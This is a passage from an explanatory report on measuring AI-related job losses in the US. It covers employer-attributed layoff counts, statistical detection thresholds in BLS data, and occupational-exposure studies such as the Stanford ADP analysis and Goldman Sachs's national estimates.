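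| Total | 10,600 | 112,000 | 3.4 million |
| Share of national layoffs | 0.06% | 0.65% | 20% |

The middle estimate is close to the unadjusted 0.71% mostly by chance. The discounts removed about 87,000 announced cuts, and the unannounced layoffs added back nearly as many. Changing one assumption can move the estimate well away from 0.71%. If only a quarter of the office layoffs were at workplaces that use AI, the total falls to about 73,000, or 0.4%. If AI caused 20% of the decisions to shrink or reorganize, the total rises to about 189,000, or 1.1%.

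A range of 0.4% to 1.1% is therefore a fairer way to report the middle case than 0.65%. Gallup found that 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason, which falls within this range and would imply about 170,000 layoffs. Gallup's figure is only a loose check, but it doesn't depend on Challenger's count. None of these estimates includes jobs that employers left unfilled.

The weakest assumption is the 10%. No public data show how often AI is the reason for an unannounced reorganization, and errors in the other steps matter less. A figure of 2% or 3% would be more appropriate if small employers have barely begun to replace staff with AI, while 20% would be defensible if they do so quietly and often.

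### Common errors

Most wrong answers come from combining numbers that cover different periods, places or things.

- Dividing a year's cuts by a month's layoffs. The 121,401 cuts from January to October equal 7.7% of October's layoffs, which is about eleven times the correct share. Cumulative counts make this worse. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. That is 13% of one month's layoffs but only about 0.3% of the roughly 72 million layoffs over the whole period.

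- Dividing worldwide cuts by US layoffs. November's 20,992 AI cuts equal 1.3% of October's layoffs, the latest available. If Procter & Gamble's worldwide plan supplied 15,600 of them, as seems likely, the share without it is 0.3%. Oracle's 21,000 and Meta's 8,000 need the same care.

- Comparing gross cuts with net job growth. Payrolls grew by 3,000 in September after revisions, and employers attributed 3,961 cuts to AI, so AI cuts were 132% of job growth. Before the revisions, when the bureau put growth at 60,000, they were 7%. In October they were 0.9%. These percentages mean nothing, because net growth is the small difference between millions of hires and millions of separations. An estimate of AI's net effect, such as Goldman's 11,000 jobs a month, is the right kind of number to set beside payroll growth.

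- Subtracting one estimate from another that measures something else. The same Goldman note put construction employment tied to data centers 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. It is tempting to subtract the 208,000 layoffs and announce that AI has created 111,000 jobs. But the layoff figure is a count of announcements since 2023, and the construction figure is a statistical estimate from an earlier starting point. Neither covers attrition, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

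- Confusing two percentages with different bases. Layoffs were 1.0% of employment in October, and AI-attributed cuts were 0.7% of layoffs over ten months. Placed side by side, they can suggest that AI explains 70% of layoffs. In fact the 0.7% is a share of the 1.0%, so AI-attributed cuts averaged less than 0.01% of employment a month.

- Treating a share of managers as a share of jobs. In a November poll of 1,000 managers that EconoTimes reported, 41% connected planned layoffs to AI or automation. Managers could choose several reasons, and the poll didn't ask how many jobs each one would cost.

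## How large a loss must be before national data can show it

The middle estimate of 112,000 AI layoffs in ten months is about 11,000 a month, and the cuts that employers attributed to AI averaged 12,900 a month through November. Neither number is large enough to show in the monthly layoff figures, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics can't distinguish a change of less than 237,000 from sampling error.

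### The minimum significant change

JOLTS estimates layoffs at millions of workplaces from a sample of about 21,000. A different sample would have given a somewhat different total, even if every employer answered accurately. The difference between the estimate and the result of a full count is the sampling error. Its size in a particular month is unknown, but statisticians can calculate its typical size, called the standard error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally uses a range of 1.65 standard errors on either side of an estimate, which has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

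The same rule gives a threshold for the change between two months:

minimum significant change = 1.65 × standard error of the change

In its table for December 2025 to January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the threshold for a statistically significant change in layoffs and discharges at 237,000, which implies a standard error of about 144,000. Layoffs fell by 35,000 that month, well below the threshold. The table for April to May used the same threshold because the bureau updates its standard errors only once a year. The threshold is about 18 times the average monthly number of AI-attributed cuts and six times the peak of 38,579 in May.

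Those ratios overstate how easily the data could show AI's effect. The threshold applies to the change from one month to the next, and AI layoffs that continue at 12,900 a month add nothing to that change. AI-attributed cuts rose by about 17,000 from April to May, and the threshold is 14 times that increase.

A real change can also fail the test. If layoffs truly rose by 237,000, the estimate would pass only about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The true rise would have to be about 358,000, or a fifth of all monthly layoffs, to have an 80% chance of passing.

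The Bureau of Labor Statistics also compares each month with the same month a year earlier. It found that layoffs fell by 223,000 between September 2025 and September 2026, just over the threshold of 219,000. The falls in the year to February and the year to April were about 120,000 each and did not reach the threshold.

September's result is reasonable evidence that total layoffs fell, but we can learn little from it about layoffs caused by AI. Leisure and hospitality accounted for 77,000 of the fall and construction for 58,000. If AI layoffs had risen by 13,000 while all other layoffs fell by 236,000, the published figure would have been the same.

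### The payroll count and the unemployment rate

The payroll survey has a much larger sample than JOLTS, so its estimates are more precise. In recent years the bureau has put the 90% margin of error for a monthly change in payrolls at roughly 120,000 to 140,000 jobs. With a margin of 130,000, the range around November's estimated loss of 6,000 jobs runs from a loss of 136,000 to a gain of 124,000, which includes the gain of about 90,000 that forecasters had expected.

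A net loss of 15,000 jobs a month, close to Goldman's April estimate of AI's effect, is about a ninth of the 130,000 margin.

The usual margin of error for a monthly change in the unemployment rate is about 0.2 percentage points, or about 340,000 people in a labor force of about 171 million. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, calculates that the rate fell by 0.11 points in November, which is within that margin. He advises reading several reports together. The rate fell by 0.27 points over six months, which is better evidence of improvement than any one month's figure.

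| Measure | 90% margin for a monthly change | Size compared with AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges | 237,000 | 18 times the average monthly AI-attributed cuts |
| Payroll employment | about 130,000 | 9 times a net loss of 15,000 jobs |
| Unemployment rate | about 0.2 points, or 340,000 people | 26 times the average monthly AI-attributed cuts |

Weekly unemployment claims have no sampling error, but 12,900 layoffs a month would add at most 3,000 claims a week, about 1.5% of the recent average of 194,000. A holiday that falls in a different week can easily move the seasonally adjusted figure by more than that.

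### How long a steady loss takes to show

Averaging several months reduces noise, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose an analyst compares average layoffs over *n* months with the average over the *n* months before. If the sampling errors are independent from month to month, the threshold falls to

237,000 ÷ √*n*

Comparing a year of data on each side substantially lowers the smallest detectable rise, to about 68,000 a month, but that is still five times the average AI-attributed cuts of 12,900 a month. Detecting a rise of 12,900 would take about 340 months, or 28 years, on each side, with nothing else changing in the meantime. These figures also assume that sampling errors are independent from month to month, which isn't exactly right because employers stay in the sample for many months.

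Small changes in averages therefore need to be interpreted carefully too. Berger (2026), in *JOLTS Recap (September)*, found that layoffs were 2.3% lower in the first nine months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. That is a drop of about 40,000 a month, which is below the roughly 88,000 that would be needed to detect a change in this comparison on the same assumptions.

Payroll employment is more promising because net losses accumulate. If AI removes 15,000 jobs in January and another 15,000 in February, employment at the end of February is 30,000 lower than it would have been. How quickly the total becomes visible depends on whether the errors accumulate as well:

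| Months of losing 15,000 jobs | Total loss | Margin if monthly errors accumulate | Margin if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| 9 | 135,000 | 390,000 | 130,000 |
| 12 | 180,000 | 450,000 | 130,000 |
| 36 | 540,000 | 780,000 | 130,000 |
| 76 | 1,140,000 | 1,133,000 | 130,000 |

The third column multiplies 130,000 by the square root of the number of months, which is how independent errors add up. The loss does not exceed this margin until month 76, more than six years after it begins. The last column assumes that the error in the job count never grows beyond one month's margin, which the loss exceeds in nine months.

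The payroll survey estimates each month's employment from the previous month's, so errors carry forward. Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects the count using employers' unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 95% of payroll jobs. This correction, called a benchmark, removes most of the accumulated sampling error. The benchmark for March normally doesn't enter the payroll figures until the following February, so the correction for March 2027 is due in early 2028.

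Even with a perfect job count, we would still have to estimate what employment would have been without AI, which is harder. Payrolls grew by 885,000 in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. If AI had removed 180,000 jobs, growth without it would have been 1,065,000, and most people would have found either number believable.

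### Immigration and the expected rate of job growth

One way to judge whether job growth is weak is to compare it with break-even growth, the monthly gain in employment that would leave the unemployment rate unchanged. Break-even growth depends mainly on how fast the supply of workers grows. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, estimate that it fell from a peak of about 250,000 a month in 2023 to roughly 10,000 by July 2025. From August to December 2025 it averaged −3,000, so employment could shrink slightly without raising the unemployment rate.

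Someone still using the 2023 figure would think the US was missing about 250,000 jobs a month, and might blame AI for some of them. The newer figure is also uncertain. When Cheremukhin and colleagues assumed that the share of people in the labor force stayed constant, they estimated break-even growth at the end of 2025 at about 30,000 jobs a month. Their two estimates differ by about twice the assumed AI loss of 15,000.

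Waiting longer doesn't solve this problem. If the baseline is wrong by 30,000 jobs a month and AI eliminates 15,000 a month, then after a year the error is 360,000 jobs and the AI loss is 180,000. Both grow at a constant rate, so the loss stays half the size of the error.

Better immigration data would help, because estimates of recent flows differ widely. Cheremukhin and colleagues put net unauthorized immigration in 2025 at −548,000, while the Congressional Budget Office projected −365,000. The gap is about 15,000 people a month, the same size as the AI loss, though not all of those people would have had jobs. In January 2026, after the year had ended, Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026) still put total net migration in 2025 anywhere between −295,000 and −10,000 in *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*. For 2026, AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration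 Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) projects between −890,000 and −340,000, a range of 550,000 people whose midpoint implies a shrinking US population.

Lower immigration also means that a small AI effect would be larger relative to job growth. Payrolls grew by an average of 58,000 a month over the six months to November, so an AI-driven loss of 15,000 jobs a month would have removed about a fifth of the growth that would otherwise have occurred. In 2023 the same loss would have been negligible by comparison. It now matters more to the economy and makes a negative month more likely, but the survey's margin of error has not narrowed.

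### Revisions and missing replies

Revisions to the first estimate of a month's job growth are often larger than AI's probable effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) revised July's payroll figure from a loss of 23,000 jobs to a gain of 21,000. November's report lowered the September and October figures by a combined 78,000 jobs, more than five months of losses at 15,000 a month.

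JOLTS has the same problem. The bureau first estimated that layoffs rose by 41,000 from April to May, when employers were attributing a record number of cuts to AI. It later put the rise at about 94,000, and that revision of about 53,000 was larger than the month's AI-attributed cuts. For October 2025, the bureau raised its estimate of hires by 219,000, an unusually large change, because it had not aligned the first estimate with the payroll survey as it usually does. It also revises the previous five years of estimates when it publishes each January's data.

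Benchmark corrections can be far larger. In September 2025 the bureau made a preliminary estimate that payrolls that March were 911,000 lower than it had reported. At 15,000 jobs a month, AI would take about five years to eliminate that many. Preliminary estimates can also change, and Berger (2026) noted in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that tax records due in December could bring "revisions to revisions".

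Falling response rates can bias the JOLTS estimates, and the significance test doesn't account for that. By 2025 only about a third of the workplaces in the sample were replying, compared with nearly 60% before the pandemic. The standard error includes the added noise from fewer replies, but not the bias from losing particular kinds of employers. If a company that has just dismissed its human resources staff has no one left to fill in the form, JOLTS will miss the kind of layoff at issue here. The bureau adjusts for missing replies, but it has to assume that the employers who don't answer resemble those who do.

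The household survey has a break every January, when the bureau adopts new population estimates without revising earlier months. The million-person fall in the labor force that seemed to support Carl Weinberg's explanation for weak payrolls probably comes from this break. Berger points to an experimental bureau series that removes the break and shows the labor force growing by 337,000 over the year. This is still slow growth, but it makes the shortage of workers look much less severe. The unemployment rate is safer to compare across January because it is a ratio, and the new estimates change both parts of it.

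### Converting layoffs into unemployment

A layoff adds to unemployment only until the person finds work or stops looking. When layoffs continue at a steady rate, the number of people unemployed because of them settles at

people unemployed = people laid off each month × average months out of work

If 13,000 people are laid off each month and stay out of work for an average of six months, the number out of work at one time levels off at 78,000. It takes several months to reach that level, where as many people leave the group each month as join it. In a labor force of 171 million, 78,000 people add just under 0.05 percentage points to the unemployment rate, about a quarter of the margin of error for a monthly change.

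Six months is probably too high. The median unemployed person in November had been looking for 12.2 weeks, which would give about 36,000 people, or 0.02 points, though that median covers people who are still searching and will be out of work for longer. The calculation also overstates the effect on unemployment by assuming that everyone who is laid off becomes unemployed, when some go straight to another job and others retire. But it may miss some unemployment too, because a laid-off worker who finds a job quickly may have taken it from another applicant, who then stays unemployed for longer.

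Berger argues that the median of 12.2 weeks, a five-year high, is a sign of an improving job market rather than evidence that AI has made jobs harder to find. Nearly all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, while the number looking for longer barely changed. Because fewer of the unemployed had recently started looking, the median rose without anyone's search having to take longer.

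The same formula shows which of the earlier estimates the unemployment rate can test:

| Assumption about AI layoffs | Layoffs a month | People unemployed after six months | Added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | about 1,100 | 6,000 | less than 0.01 points |
| Average AI-attributed cuts | 13,000 | 78,000 | just under 0.05 points |
| 20% of layoffs in office-based industries | 61,000 | 366,000 | 0.2 points |
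| 20% of all layoffs | 340,000 | 2 million | 1.2 points |

If AI caused 20% of all layoffs, it would raise the unemployment rate by more than a percentage point. The rate has fallen in 2026, so other causes would have had to lower it by even more while hiring was slow, which is possible but very hard to believe.

In the 61,000 case, the extra 0.2 points is at the edge of what the survey can detect in one month, and an ordinary improvement elsewhere in the economy could hide it completely. National unemployment figures therefore give good grounds for rejecting an AI effect of hundreds of thousands of layoffs a month, but they can't distinguish 60,000 from 13,000, or 13,000 from zero.

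### Testing smaller groups

A loss that disappears in the national total might show up in the industry where it is concentrated. Thresholds for single industries are much lower in absolute terms. They are usually higher as a share of the industry's layoffs, because JOLTS samples fewer workplaces in each one:

| Industry | Monthly threshold | Layoffs in September 2026 | Threshold as a share of layoffs |
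|---|---|---|---|
| All | 237,000 | 1,641,000 | 14% |
| Professional and business services | 115,000 | 419,000 | 27% |
| Retail trade | 57,000 | 151,000 | 38% |
| Information | 20,000 | 46,000 | 43% |
| Finance and insurance | 18,000 | 39,000 | 46% |

Looking at finance and insurance separately helps only if AI's effect is concentrated there. An extra 18,000 layoffs in that industry would raise its layoffs by almost half but would equal only 1% of the national total.

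Events unrelated to AI also affect small groups more. Layoffs in transportation and warehousing rose by 103,000 in December 2025, nearly three times the Bureau of Labor Statistics' threshold of 35,000 for statistical significance. In January they fell by 55,000, which was also significant. Delivery companies hire and lay off many temporary workers around the holidays, so an unusual season could explain both changes. In April, retail layoffs fell by 88,000, another significant change.

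Searching through many industries also produces false positives. The monthly table has more than 30 rows, counting regions and subgroups, so at a 90% confidence level about three would show a statistically significant change by chance in a month when nothing had really changed. An analyst who picks out the largest increase and then looks for an AI explanation will often be explaining noise.

### Layoffs in the information sector

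In early 2026, an AI effect on layoffs seemed most visible in the information sector, which has about 2.9 million jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that the sector's layoff rate rose from 1.3% in March 2025 to 2.4% in March 2026, the largest increase of any sector. The national rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%.

The increase was statistically significant over the year, but not from February to March 2026. In that month, the rate rose by 0.5 points and layoffs by 13,000, below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' thresholds of 0.7 points and 20,000. Over the whole year, the rate rose by 1.1 points, above the 0.8-point threshold for an annual change in this sector. Indeed's figures are seasonally adjusted and the bureau's annual test isn't, but the unadjusted rate also rose by 0.9 points in the year to February, from 1.1% to 2.0%, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs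 and Discharges Rate* (2026). The rise was therefore probably real, though the evidence is somewhat weaker because this sector attracted attention for having the largest increase.

It did not last through the summer. The rate fell by 0.1 percentage points in April and 0.2 in May. In September the sector had only 8,000 more layoffs than a year earlier, well below the annual threshold of 23,000, and its rate was about 1.6%. In October layoffs rose by 25,000, more than the monthly threshold. If September's figure has not been revised, the sector had about 71,000 layoffs in October and a rate close to 2.5%, slightly above March's. October's number is a first estimate and may change.

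Such a rise can reverse within a month. The layoff rate in professional and business services also reached 2.4% in March, up from 1.7% a year earlier, after layoffs rose by 99,000 in a month. In April, layoffs fell by 112,000.

The two spikes, with a quieter summer between them, look more like several large employers cutting staff at about the same time than like software steadily taking over people's work. AI could still be a cause, since companies tend to make even gradual changes in a few big rounds of layoffs. But the sector has had similar spikes before. Its unadjusted rate was 2.5% in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, compared with a long-run average of 1.18%.

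Several other explanations fit. HCAMag's *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics* lists high interest rates, which make it more expensive for technology companies to raise money, and the aftermath of an earlier hiring boom. The sector also includes film production, where jobs end when a project does, and publishers and broadcasters that have been losing advertising for years. JOLTS doesn't separate layoffs in these industries from those at software companies. The payroll survey publishes employment for narrower industries, so an analyst can at least check whether job losses are in software or in film.

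Timing doesn't show whether AI caused job losses either. The information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, when employers attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI. But many of the people whose layoffs were announced in May would have left by August, so the August losses could include cuts attributed to AI months earlier.

Job cuts announced by technology companies give a rough idea of how large a change to expect. These companies announced 155,126 cuts in the first eight months of 2026, up from 102,239 in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). The increase is about 6,600 a month. Even if AI had caused all of those extra cuts, and all had been US layoffs in the information sector, the increase would have been less than a third of the annual threshold.

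September's failed test is therefore very weak evidence that AI had no effect on the sector. The estimated rise of 8,000 layoffs has a margin of error of 23,000, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of 15,000 to a rise of 31,000. A rise of 31,000 would have increased the sector's layoffs by about 80% in a year, from roughly 38,000 to 69,000.

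## Estimating AI's effect without employers' explanations

An AI effect of 10,000 or 20,000 jobs a month is too small to find in national totals, and employers' explanations are unreliable, so many economists compare occupations instead. If AI is eliminating jobs, employment should do worse in customer service, where AI can do much of the work, than in roofing, where it can do very little. This method requires a score for how much of each occupation's work AI could do, and a way to separate AI's effect from other differences between occupations.

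### How exposure scores work

Most exposure scores start with O*NET, a federal database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For one widely used set, published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, the language model GPT-4 rated every task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average of its task scores. For example, a clerk's job with four tasks that score 1, four that score 0.5 and two that score 0 has an exposure of 0.6.

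The score describes work that AI could speed up, whether or not any employer uses it. It doesn't mean 60% of clerks will lose their jobs, because faster work can lead to fewer clerks or to more output. The ratings also come from an early model, so they may miss work that newer AI agents can do.

Other scores measure actual use of AI. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks which O*NET tasks people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for. It separates conversations in which Claude does the task from those in which Claude helps a person do it. The index covers only Anthropic's products, and people may use other companies' AI for different work.

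Some researchers also try to predict whether AI will replace workers or help them. Goldman Sachs compares customer service representatives with interior designers, whose jobs are both exposed to AI. Designers deal with more unstructured problems and have to visit sites, so AI is more likely to make them more productive than to replace them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now also has an official classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

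### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a city has 1,000 customer service agents and 1,000 nursing aides before AI spreads, and three years later it has 940 agents and 1,060 aides. The fall of 6% among agents could have many causes, including a weak economy. The aides show how employment changed in an occupation that AI barely affects, so an analyst can subtract their growth from that of the agents:

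effect = (change in exposed jobs) − (change in less exposed jobs)

effect = −6% − 6% = −12 percentage points

This method is called difference-in-differences. Subtracting "before" from "after" removes permanent differences between the occupations, and subtracting one occupation's change from the other's removes anything that affects both equally. With hundreds of occupations, economists usually do the same thing with a regression:

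*y*ₒₜ = αₒ + γₜ + β(*exposure*ₒ × *after*ₜ) + εₒₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of employment in occupation *o* at time *t*. αₒ accounts for permanent differences between occupations, γₜ accounts for what affects all occupations at a given time, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *After* is 0 before AI spread and 1 afterward. β is the estimate of AI's effect. It is about −0.12 in the example, where exposure is 1 for agents and 0 for aides.

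The estimate is right only if several conditions hold:

- Without AI, both groups would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If customer service was already growing 4 points more slowly over any three-year period, AI's effect in the example is 8 points rather than 12.
- Nothing else hit the exposed occupations harder at the same time.
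- AI didn't affect the less exposed occupations.
- The "before" period really is free of AI's effects. Most studies start the "after" period in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, although few employers were using it then.

### Why a gap is not a national total

Even a correct gap doesn't show how many jobs the country has lost. Suppose that, without AI, the city would have kept exactly 1,000 agents and 1,000 aides. AI could then produce a gap of 12 points in several ways:

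| What AI did | Agents | Aides | Gap | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated 120 agents' jobs | 880 | 1,000 | −12 points | −120 |
| Led 60 people to become aides instead of agents | 940 | 1,060 | −12 points | 0 |
| Created 120 jobs for aides | 1,000 | 1,120 | −12 points | +120 |
| Eliminated 60 jobs in each occupation | 940 | 940 | 0 | −120 |

Economists call this the missing intercept problem. γₜ captures anything that happens to every occupation, including any effect AI has on the whole economy. To turn a gap into a national total, analysts have to assume what AI did to the less exposed occupations, and they usually assume it did nothing, as in the first row. That is hard to defend if displaced workers move into those occupations or AI investment changes spending across the economy.

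### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which provides payroll services to firms with more than 26 million US workers. It followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. The researchers used the GPT-4 ratings to sort occupations into five groups, or quintiles.

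Across all ages, they found little sign of job losses. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed quintile. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. In the two most exposed quintiles, their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, there would be 110 for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, which gives the study's main result:

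0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1 ≈ −19%

The 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, not a fall in their total employment. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Employment grew in every older group, so young workers did fall behind, but most of the 19% gap reflects a change in which jobs they hold.

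In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a headline 16% relative decline for the same age group, using data through September 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 19%. The 16% comes from comparing more and less exposed jobs after removing anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a drop in its sales, while the 19% is a simple ratio with no such adjustment. By the simple ratio, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points in eleven months.

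The researchers also improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing codes, since about 30% of the sample had no job title. The simple gap stayed similar, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the within-firm estimates became more sensitive to technical choices. This weakens the case somewhat, because the within-firm comparison better guarded against the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling companies. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not present them as estimates of what AI caused.

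The paper's most direct evidence for AI comes from Anthropic's usage data. Among the youngest workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks outright, by about 10 points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in this kind of use. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for workers over 50. Occupations where people used Claude as a helper showed no such gap. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but the pattern isn't conclusive, because tasks that are easy to hand to software may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad.

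The larger doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The gap between the most and least exposed quintiles of young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the survey, which was within the survey's margin of error.

In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health care and public administration, the most exposed jobs did 7 points worse than the least exposed in the ADP data but 25 points better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference between the sources. Without weights, the survey's overall gap rises to 4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's.

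Scaling the ADP gap up to the whole country would give six times as many missing jobs as using the survey. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, so some of the young people missing from it may be working at small or new companies.

### Studies that find little or no effect

In its first analysis, in 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, measured how the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk should have fallen. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the researchers found broad stability instead.

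In its October 14, 2026 update, the lab similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that changes in the occupational mix followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. In the Stanford data, the two quintiles most exposed to AI had about 57% of young workers' jobs in 2022. If employment fell 11% in those quintiles and rose 10% in the others, that share would drop to about 52%. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so the shift amounts to about half a percent of all workers over three and a half years, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss.

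The Yale findings are good evidence against large losses across all ages, but weak evidence about people starting their careers. Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied this group in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the household survey to look at people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, and because they thought 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use to matter.

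Fairlie and Wu compared that summer with the previous four years, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young workers without degrees. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, although including them made the rate itself nearly two percentage points higher.

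This test can understate AI's effect because its baseline includes years when AI may already have raised graduates' unemployment. Suppose AI had no effect in 2022 and 2023, then raised their unemployment rate by one percentage point in 2024 and kept it there. The average effect over the four baseline years would be half a point, so the comparison would find only half of AI's effect in 2026. The household survey also includes few recent graduates each month, so small effects are hard to detect. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, so the test also misses any effect on the kind of work graduates find.

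There is some evidence that this kind of downgrading has happened. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually took before AI spread. In the Census Bureau's edition of the paper, new graduates with the most exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates going into lower-paying industries, which an unemployment rate would not show.

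The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI probably isn't behind the weak market for graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. This is difference-in-differences reasoning without the regression, and it too can mislead if unemployment rose in the two groups for different reasons. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people there are taking longer to find work.

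AI could lower pay instead of employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses difference-in-differences on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It counts an occupation as highly exposed to AI if its score from Anthropic's usage data is at least 0.5. After 2023, those occupations had a 6.7% decline in "real wage growth" and no detectable change in employment.

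That wording is ambiguous, but Edlich and Slok seem to mean that wages were 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been. They also estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. If they meant that raises shrank by 6.7%, a 3% annual raise would have become 2.8%, which would hardly matter.

The effect was largest for low earners, at 10.7% for the bottom quarter by wage and 24.3% for service workers, while the highest earners showed no significant effect. This pattern calls for caution because low-wage workers got unusually large raises in the tight labor market after the pandemic, and a return to normal raises could look like an effect of AI. The Stanford researchers found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, though their data exclude bonuses, commissions and tips.

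### Goldman Sachs's national estimate

Goldman Sachs goes further, using the gaps between occupations to estimate a national effect. In April 2026, it estimated a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month from AI.

Nobody counted these jobs. As Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, the figure is an inference from a regression. An estimate of this kind takes four steps:

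1. Give each occupation a score for substitution (AI replacing workers) and another for augmentation (AI making them more productive). Goldman combined its earlier displacement score with an index of complementarity that economists at the International Monetary Fund developed.
2. Estimate how employment growth varied with each score.
3. Multiply those relationships by each occupation's scores and its number of workers, then add up the results.
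4. Subtract the jobs that augmentation added (about 9,000 a month) from those that substitution removed (about 25,000).

Only the fourth step is simple arithmetic. The first depends on judgments about which jobs need a human. The second treats the relationship between exposure and employment as AI's effect, although other causes could explain part of it. The third has the missing intercept problem, because it requires assuming that AI had no effect on an occupation with scores of zero.

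Goldman also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. A loss of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 in a year, which is 0.11% of a labor force of 171 million. The two estimates match if every missing job left one more person unemployed. Some of those people would have found other work or stopped looking. But the 0.1 is rounded and could be as low as 0.05, so the estimates are compatible even if only about half of those people stayed unemployed.

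The estimate fell to about 11,000 by June. Lichtenberg attributes the improvement to data center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month and which April's estimate had only partly counted. The fall therefore didn't mean that AI was replacing fewer office workers. But subtracting 9,000 from April's 16,000 would give 7,000, not 11,000. If Goldman counted all the construction jobs, the loss elsewhere must have grown to about 20,000 a month, even though the net loss shrank.

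In August, Goldman published results by occupation and industry. Across more than 800 occupations, an AI exposure of 10% was associated with annual US employment growth about 0.1 percentage points lower, according to City AM's *Goldman*. For entry-level workers, growth was more than 0.2 points lower. Management consulting, advertising, software publishing and call centers were among the industries where employment was furthest below past trends.

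The August result gives a rough check on the national estimate. With 160 million payroll jobs, annual growth that is 0.1 percentage points lower means 160,000 fewer jobs a year, or about 13,000 a month. That is between Goldman's April and June figures, but it assumes that average exposure is 10%. At 20%, the same relationship implies about 27,000 a month. An analyst could therefore double the estimated national loss by choosing a broader exposure score, without any new evidence of lost jobs.

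More recently, Goldman said in a late October memo that AI's impact had spread beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. In the latest update, Goldman's Sarah Dong wrote that AI's effect had become "increasingly visible in recent months".

In June, Goldman found that unemployment among young technology workers was back in line with the rest of the industry, but the latest update put it above the industry's average. Because the measure changed direction within six months, it may be mostly noise.

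Goldman's larger number, that AI could displace one in 11 workers, is a forecast. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do again, estimates from a period of economic growth will understate AI's eventual effect.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once each result is matched to the people and outcome it describes.

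| Study | Data | Who | Baseline | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls | Ages 22 to 25 | November 2022 | Employment |
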